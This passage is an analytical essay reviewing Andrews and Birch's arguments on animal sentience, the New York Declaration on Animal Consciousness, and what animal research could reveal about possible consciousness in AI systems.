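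Andrews and Birch therefore end the essay by calling for investment in animal cognition research on a scale similar to the recent spending on AI. Governments have funded large scientific projects before, including the Human Genome Project and the BRAIN Initiative in neuroscience. Andrews and Birch also want a new generation of scientists trained to study bees and worms as well as apes.

### Does the argument work?

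The plan to study sentient invertebrates in order to find a theory of sentience may seem circular, because we would have to know that a crab is sentient before we had the theory. Andrews and Birch reply that the gaming problem does not arise for crabs. Nobody engineered them to behave like people, and they have not learned from human writing. When an animal displays a long and varied list of markers, they argue, the best explanation is that it is sentient. Birch draws much the same contrast in an interview with Dan Falk for Undark, *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI*, where he says that with AI "there will always be plausible alternative explanations".

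This is a good answer to the charge that animals and chatbots are in the same position, but a smaller circularity remains. The pain markers are based on what pain does for humans, so a search that relies on them will tend to pick out animals whose pain works like ours. Some of the features those animals share may reflect how scientists chose them. Studying the underlying mechanisms as well as the behaviour should reduce this bias, and the essay suggests looking at octopuses' sleep and their response to the drug MDMA. It is hard to see how to remove the bias entirely.

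The authors also admit that sentience may have evolved only once. The last common ancestor of humans, bees and octopuses, a tiny worm-like creature that lived more than 500 million years ago, may itself have been sentient. In that case, they write, "we really are stuck with the N = 1 problem". They add that discovering this would still be useful, because it would count against theories that tie sentience to special brain regions such as the human cerebral cortex. That is true, but evidence against some theories would not supply the independent cases of sentience that the argument needs.

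The concession should trouble Andrews more than Birch, because Andrews had given a talk called "All Animals Are Conscious" at the University of Warwick in November 2021. The more widespread consciousness is among animals, the more plausible it is that they all inherited it from one ancestor, and the weaker the case for several origins. All animals could still be conscious if their lineages became so separately, but each claim makes the other harder to defend.

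A French translation of Birch and Andrews's essay *To Understand AI Sentience, First Understand it in Animals* (2024) appeared with commentaries in a special issue of the journal *Intellectica* on philosophy and language models. In *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, Evers (2024) accepts that research on animals other than mammals is relevant to AI, but thinks three matters need more attention: the change from carbon to silicon, the justification for precautions when there is no evidence of sentience, and how sentience in a non-living thing might differ from ours.

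The point about precaution is fair. Andrews and Birch can treat the markers as evidence of sentience in a brain emulation but not in a language model, because on their own account gaming has made a language model's markers worthless. Any case for caution about language models must therefore rest on something else, such as our ignorance of what sentience requires. Dissimilarity is a deeper difficulty. The proposed method identifies what sentient animals have in common, so at best it could detect machines that resemble them in the relevant ways, and it would miss a machine that was sentient in some other way.

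In *To Understand Sentience in AI, First Understand it in Animals*, Pasti (2024) argues that language models cannot be sentient because they "hallucinate" (produce fluent falsehoods) and do not really grasp the meaning of the words they generate. Pasti adds that even asking whether they are sentient probably projects the traits of living beings onto machines. This is a sound objection to taking a chatbot at its word, and Andrews and Birch would agree with it, but it does not prove that the chatbot feels nothing. Sentience is a capacity for feelings, and a crab can presumably feel pain without grasping the meaning of any word. As Andrews argued in earlier work with Huss, the claim that something lacks a trait needs as much support as the claim that it has one.

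Evers's first point, about carbon and silicon, leads to the most serious worry about the whole strategy. Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods have differently organized brains, so comparing them could show that sentience does not need a cortex. But they are all living things with cells, metabolisms and nervous systems, so comparing them cannot show whether sentience could exist without these. Even if sentience evolved 40 times on Earth, all 40 cases would be biological. We would still have the N = 1 problem at the level of life itself, where Andrews and Birch found it.

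A brain emulation would keep the organisation of an animal's brain but change the material. A perfect emulation would behave just like the animal whether or not it felt anything, so we could not tell from its behaviour whether the material matters for sentience.

Birch has acknowledged the problem, telling Undark that sentience may depend on special features of a biological brain and that it is not clear how anyone could test this. He put the chance of our ever creating sentient AI at about 50:50. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel examines the case for the view that only living things can be conscious, and finds neither of the two main versions entirely compelling. He observes that defenders of the view often leave it unclear which property computers lack and why it should matter. The worry therefore limits what animal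 research could prove about computers, but it does not prove that computers cannot feel. Animal research could still be useful by revealing that some AI systems lack a kind of processing that every sentient animal has.

### Where the two authors have gone since

Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) is about how to act under uncertainty about sentience in humans, other animals and AI. In 2025 he set out his position on AI in a preprint, *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*, partly because he thought the debate was splitting into two camps that mocked each other.

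In the manifesto, Birch identifies two challenges. Millions of users will soon credit AI friends, partners and assistants with human-like consciousness because of mimicry and role-play, and we don't know how to prevent this. AI might also achieve some form of consciousness, and our theories are too immature for us to tell whether it has. Birch's "centrism" is the view that we have to take both challenges seriously. But work on one can undermine work on the other. Telling the public that chatbots are mere mimics may make conscious AI sound impossible, while research into conscious AI may encourage people to see consciousness in their chatbots. He proposes two research programmes, one to help users avoid unwarranted conclusions and one to develop better tests for consciousness, and argues that the two can be consistent.

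The first challenge is the gaming problem on the scale of a whole society. The second differs somewhat from the *Aeon* essay, because Birch now expects that any consciousness in AI would be profoundly alien, with little resemblance to the human kind. If so, the features that octopuses and mammals share may be a poorer guide to AI consciousness than the essay suggested. Evers has a similar worry about dissimilarity. Birch's prediction is also bold for someone who stresses how immature the theories are. He still thinks that good tests are achievable, though a long way off. In April 2026, a notice for the video *Is AI already conscious?* (2026) described him as arguing against quick dismissals of AI consciousness, partly because until recently people underestimated the capacity of animals, infants and patients with brain injuries to suffer.

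Andrews's later statements on AI are shorter. In April 2024 she gave a keynote at York called "Chat GPT and bumblebees", and her website still lists robots and AIs among the subjects of her work on personhood. She writes in her summary of an article from the same year that reliable tests of consciousness, for animals or for AIs, will need a secure theory first. The *Aeon* essay makes the same point about AI. However, she no longer thinks that markers can settle which animals are conscious, and the essay relied on markers to identify the animals from which the theory would be developed.

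## The case for treating all animals as conscious, 2022 to 2026

Andrew Crump, Jonathan Birch and three colleagues proposed eight criteria, or markers, for judging whether animals such as crabs and lobsters feel pain. In a commentary, *Does the sentience framework imply all animals are sentient?*, Andrews (2022) replied that these were a small part of the possible evidence, since other things could also be signs of pain and pain is only one kind of feeling. Branding, in *Can a marker approach exclude?*, quotes her view that such tests "are not a decision procedure to sort sentient from non-sentient beings".

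Crump and colleagues answered in *Animal sentience research* that they wanted a framework people could use now, while scientists still disagree about what sentience is. But they had also written that an animal with one of the signs is unlikely to be sentient if good research shows it lacks the others, and Andrews does not accept that inference.

In *What is it like to be a crab?* (2023), Andrews argued that consciousness researchers had been studying the wrong animals. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had just lost a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would by then have found the neural basis of consciousness. Andrews traced part of the failure to a 1990 paper in which Francis Crick and Koch proposed starting with vision in the "higher" mammals and thought it unprofitable to argue about octopuses, fruit flies or nematodes. Mammals' visual systems have had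 more than 200 million years to become complex. Andrews compared starting with them to taking apart an electric calculator to learn how machines add, when one could begin with an abacus.

Andrews proposes studying consciousness in a simple animal, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a microscopic nematode with 302 neurons. Biologists already use it to study ageing and nicotine addiction. It gets used to being tapped and learns to avoid salt that it has encountered together with garlic. Consciousness researchers ignore it because they presume it isn't conscious. In a 2020 survey, 24 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that worms are conscious, while 39 per cent did so for future AI systems.

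### The worm trilemma

The *distribution question* is which animals are conscious. Scientists usually try to answer it by looking for markers of consciousness, and in *All animals are conscious*, Andrews (2024) tests that practice on the worm *C. elegans*. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, she applied the markers from a well-known review of octopuses and crabs and found substantial evidence of sentience in the worm. The worm has a chemical related to oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding in humans, and this chemical plays a part in the worm's learning and mating.

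This leaves three options. We can accept that the worm is conscious, which many researchers find unbelievable. We can reject the markers the worm has, but the case for consciousness in crabs and octopuses rests on the same markers, and dropping one because a worm has it assumes in advance that the worm isn't conscious. Or we can do as Andrews does and stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious.

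Her main reason is that markers can only add animals to the list. To exclude the worm, we would need a *negative marker*, a feature that counts against consciousness. The philosopher Michael Tye thinks that having only about 300 neurons is one. Andrews replies that nobody knows what kind of nervous system is even sufficient for consciousness, let alone necessary. Someone who insists on a central nervous system, for example, may be assuming that consciousness serves to bind and broadcast signals and that only a central nervous system can do this. Researchers also keep finding new markers, so more and more animals will qualify.

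Branding compares markers of consciousness to a metal detector, which finds gold rings but misses titanium. Markers drawn from humans may likewise miss unfamiliar kinds.

But the claim that missing markers are no evidence against consciousness is too strong as it stands. If finding a marker raises the probability of consciousness, failing to find it must lower that probability at least a little. Suppose that one in ten conscious species shows some behaviour, and one in a hundred unconscious species does. Starting from even odds, seeing the behaviour raises the probability of consciousness to about 91 per cent, and not seeing it lowers the probability only to about 48 per cent. But the absence of twenty such behaviours, if they were independent, would lower it to about 13 per cent. Andrews likens markers to a COVID test, and as Branding points out, a negative test makes it less likely that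 you are ill.

Her better defence is that nobody knows what proportion of conscious species show a given behaviour, because finding out would require already knowing which species are conscious. This defence has a drawback for her, since it also makes it hard to say how much evidence a *positive* result provides.

### A working hypothesis

A general theory of consciousness and a list of conscious animals still each seem to require the other, a problem that the *Aeon* essay with Birch also faced and that Branding calls a catch-22. Andrews proposes that scientists get out of it by adopting the hypothesis that all animals are conscious and moving on to the *dimensions question* of how they are conscious. For example, an animal might feel pain without dreaming, or remember past events without being aware of itself.

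This proposal about how to do research extends her earlier arguments about null hypotheses. Scientists who made the assumption would study many more species and more kinds of experience. Andrews expects their results to lead eventually to a *secure theory* that explains what consciousness is. With that theory, they could build reliable tests for animals and AI systems and return to the distribution question. Some animals might then turn out not to be conscious. Andrews has taken a similar approach to social norms with Simon Fitzpatrick and Evan Westra. Their framework compares human and animal norms along several dimensions, looking at the psychological mechanisms and social structures that support them.

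The weak point in the argument is the step from data to theory. If worms are not conscious, researchers who base a theory partly on them will mistake features of unconscious learning for features of consciousness. Andrews hopes that researchers will look for differences between conscious and unconscious behaviour within a species. They can do this in humans by asking people what they experienced. It is not clear what could replace asking when they study worms, and the obvious candidates are markers of consciousness.

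Jeff Sebo criticizes the proposal sympathetically in *Everything and nothing is conscious* (Sebo, 2026), which distinguishes the *actual hypothesis*, the one that best fits the evidence, from the *working hypothesis*, the one that does most to advance research. He agrees with Andrews that asking how animals are conscious is often more productive than asking whether they are. But researchers also want assumptions that are simple and easy to test, and these aims can conflict. It is also not obvious why the assumption should cover all animals and only animals, since sponges are animals but have no neurons. Researchers could instead presume consciousness in all living things, in everything with a nervous system, or in everything with complex cognition, and the last group might include some AI systems.

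Sebo also worries that people will come to believe a working hypothesis just because they keep hearing it. A title like "All animals are conscious" makes that more likely, even in quotation marks.

### The New York Declaration

Andrews, Birch and Sebo launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness at a conference at New York University on 19 April 2024. The text, in Andrews, Birch and colleagues (2024), *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, makes three claims:

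1. There is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to other mammals and to birds.
2. There is "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at minimum insects, decapod crustaceans such as crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses.
3. Where there is such a possibility, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

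In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, Andrews explains that the three organisers worked out the wording with 39 scholars, including neuroscientists, philosophers and researchers on animal cognition. They chose a declaration because a review article would have shown only what its authors thought. Koch, Chalmers and the neuroscientist Anil Seth signed it. Seth has written that he finds it hard to ascribe any meaningful conscious status to a nematode, but this doesn't conflict with the declaration, which doesn't mention worms.

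In York University's *Professor advances understanding of animal consciousness*, Andrews mentioned recent evidence that bumblebees seem to play for fun and that anxious crayfish behave differently after taking anti-anxiety drugs. She added that the declaration does not mean we can never eat or use such animals.

More than 80 people had signed the declaration when York University reported its launch. The count reached 480 by November 2024 and 536 by early January 2025, and an undated copy gives 570. Many experts agree with the declaration, but the count doesn't measure how many disagree, because the organisers invited signatures only from people who accepted the text.

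The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau made the best-known objection that November, in The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*. Lau had been one of Andrews and Birch's co-authors on the 2023 article in *Current Biology*. He pointed out that the declaration's background document is about *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt quality of experiences such as pain, but most of the evidence is about flexible behaviour, such as learning, memory and problem-solving. Such behaviour can occur without felt experience. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the brain's primary visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess what is there, avoid obstacles and learn to react to threats. Even decapitated insects show some signs of learning.

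Lau said he would like to believe that mammals and birds probably have experiences, but he argued that nobody can yet measure this reliably. He warned that announcing a consensus too soon could hold back the search for better measures and damage the field's reputation. He also questioned the declaration's claim of "wide agreement", since prominent sceptics such as Joseph LeDoux have doubts even about rodents.

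Birch told Lau that phenomenal consciousness and the capacities behind flexible behaviour are different concepts but may turn out to be identical or closely tied. He gave a fuller answer to this kind of scepticism in a dialogue, *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025). The moderate speaker says that a dog's excitement explains very well why it chases a ball. If we said instead that an unfelt counterpart of excitement drives the dog, we would have to invent a kind of state that we have no reason to think generally drives people. The sceptic answers that science has stricter standards than everyday life, and that we can't establish what conscious states do without relying on introspection. The moderate accepts introspection as tentative evidence, partly because rejecting it could make us miss something important about how we treat animals.

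Blindsight shows that behaviour guided by vision does not prove conscious vision. But the declaration claims strong support, which is less than proof, for consciousness in mammals and birds, and only a realistic possibility of it in insects. Lau's objection therefore most weakens the claim about mammals and birds and the talk of wide agreement, while leaving the claim of a realistic possibility largely intact.

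Others thought the declaration too timid. In *Rethinking Animal Consciousness Research to Prioritize Well-Being*, Baker, King and Lynn criticise it for failing to denounce captivity and invasive experiments in the search for markers. One of the three, the anthropologist Barbara J. King, had signed the declaration.

### The *Science* essay and the question of consistency

In February 2025 the three organisers published a short essay on method, *Evaluating animal consciousness*, in *Science* (Andrews, Birch and Sebo, 2025). According to York University's *Researchers outline new approach for better assessing animal consciousness*, researchers choose a dimension of consciousness, such as feeling pain or seeing an object, and look for markers of it in another species. Andrews, Birch and Sebo want more work on dimensions other than pain, such as joy, and more use of non-invasive methods.

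They warn that a marker's value as evidence depends on context. Conversation is a sign of certain thoughts and emotions in humans, but language models can simulate it (the gaming problem), so "linguistic behaviour alone is not strong evidence of consciousness in nonhuman systems". Andrews had made a related point in 2020, when she imagined a chatbot that passed the Turing test. She thought that people who were fooled at first might change their minds once they noticed that it had no other marker of consciousness.

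In that remark, Andrews seems to treat missing markers as evidence that the chatbot isn't conscious, although she doesn't treat them that way for the worm. The gaming problem is a better reason for her to discount the chatbot's fluency, and it doesn't apply to the worm.

The essay recommends markers less than a year after Andrews argued against relying on them. The simplest reconciliation is that markers can raise our confidence that an animal is conscious without settling which animals are. This fits her broad use of *consciousness*, on which feeling pain is enough to make an animal conscious, but an animal that doesn't feel pain might still be conscious in some other way. Evidence about a single dimension, such as pain, can therefore count for or against that dimension, but no single negative result shows that an animal isn't conscious at all.

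The declaration is harder to reconcile with the 2024 paper. It opens with the question of which animals are conscious and places animals at two levels according to the strength of the evidence. According to Andrews, part of the gap between the levels reflects which animals scientists have chosen to study. She can still endorse the declaration, because its list of invertebrates is explicitly a minimum and does not rule out other animals. But under the third claim, we should take precautions wherever there is a realistic possibility of consciousness, and anyone who applies it has to decide which animals have no such possibility. Her argument suggests that we cannot yet put any animal in that group.

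### The social origins of consciousness

In *The Social Origins of Consciousness*, published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* in November 2025, Andrews and Noam Miller suggest that consciousness first helped animals to stay together. A common view is that it originally served to steer animals, through pain and pleasure, away from injury and towards food and other things they need. Miller, who works on psychology and biology at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, had also signed the declaration.

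Their first argument is evolutionary. Animals lived in groups before the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms around 530 million years ago, but they moved slowly, if at all, and responded directly to their surroundings. Then muscles made movement faster, and neurons came between sensation and action, which let animals delay their responses or base them on learning. Neighbours became harder to predict just as new predators made company more valuable. Animals that felt bad when they were alone or uncoordinated with the group, and good when they were close to others, would have paid attention to their companions and stayed with them.

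The second argument is from neuroscience. A moving animal has to subtract the effects of its own motion from what it senses, and even early nervous systems may have had a feedback loop for this. Andrews and Miller speculate that a duplicate of this loop became the first basis of sensory awareness, and that animals kept it for its social benefits. In living vertebrates, brain networks for social behaviour overlap with those for reward. The opioid system helps regulate both pain and social behaviour, and painkillers can reduce the distress people feel at someone else's pain.

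The third argument builds on William James, who noticed that what harms us tends to hurt, and worse damage tends to hurt more. He inferred that pain must do something useful. Andrews and Miller reason that if consciousness evolved to hold groups together, social pain should be among the worst pains. They cite hamsters that push heavy doors to reach company, rats that prefer company to chocolate, and trout that endure increasingly strong shocks to get close to another fish.

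These findings show that many animals value company highly, but not that animals in general would rather suffer bodily pain than be alone. The chocolate study did not test whether animals would accept pain for company, and in the trout study the goldfish did not make the same choice as the trout.

The first argument has a more serious problem. It assumes that consciousness is widespread, and Andrews and Miller cite Andrews's 2024 paper to support the idea that all living animals are conscious. But that paper recommends the idea as an assumption for research, and an assumption adopted because it is useful can't also serve as evidence about the Cambrian. Sebo warned about this slide from working hypothesis to belief. Andrews and Miller's evolutionary history also fits badly with the claim that all animals are conscious. They compare the slow animals of the earlier period to adult sponges, and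 suggest that before flexible behaviour there was no consciousness, or at least no use for it. If so, it is hard to see why a sponge should be conscious now.

Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, gives broader reasons for caution in the same issue of the journal. Some traits are by-products of selection for something else, or accidents, rather than adaptations. We may presume that a trait is an adaptation when it is complex and takes a lot of resources to maintain, but we have no independent evidence that consciousness meets either condition. On many accounts, the useful thing is *valence*, the goodness or badness of a state. In that case, consciousness is an adaptation only if it and valence are parts of a single trait, and otherwise it is a by-product.

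Mikhalevich's point about such explanations in general applies here. An unfelt drive to approach other animals might have kept the group together just as well as loneliness. Andrews and Miller say that feelings were uniquely suited to keeping the group together, but give little argument for this. More plausibly, they allow that consciousness may have developed from brain structures that evolved for another purpose, one of the possibilities Mikhalevich wants researchers to keep open.

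Andrews and Miller do not claim that sociality is necessary for consciousness. Life elsewhere might have become conscious in another way, and a species that became solitary would not lose its feelings, because consciousness has since acquired other uses. The hypothesis therefore gives no reason to deny that an octopus or a machine is conscious just because it is solitary.

They propose two kinds of test for many species. The first would examine whether social cues attract more attention than other cues, even in species that people regard as solitary. Animals might, for instance, learn faster from social cues or remember them better. The second would examine whether animals in general tend to see agents where there are none, as Darwin's dog apparently did when the wind moved an open parasol. Little evidence on this exists so far, and one study found no such effect in rhesus monkeys that were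 shown animated shapes.

Failures across many species would count against the hypothesis, but successes would be harder to interpret, because natural selection could make an animal attentive to its companions even if it felt nothing about them.
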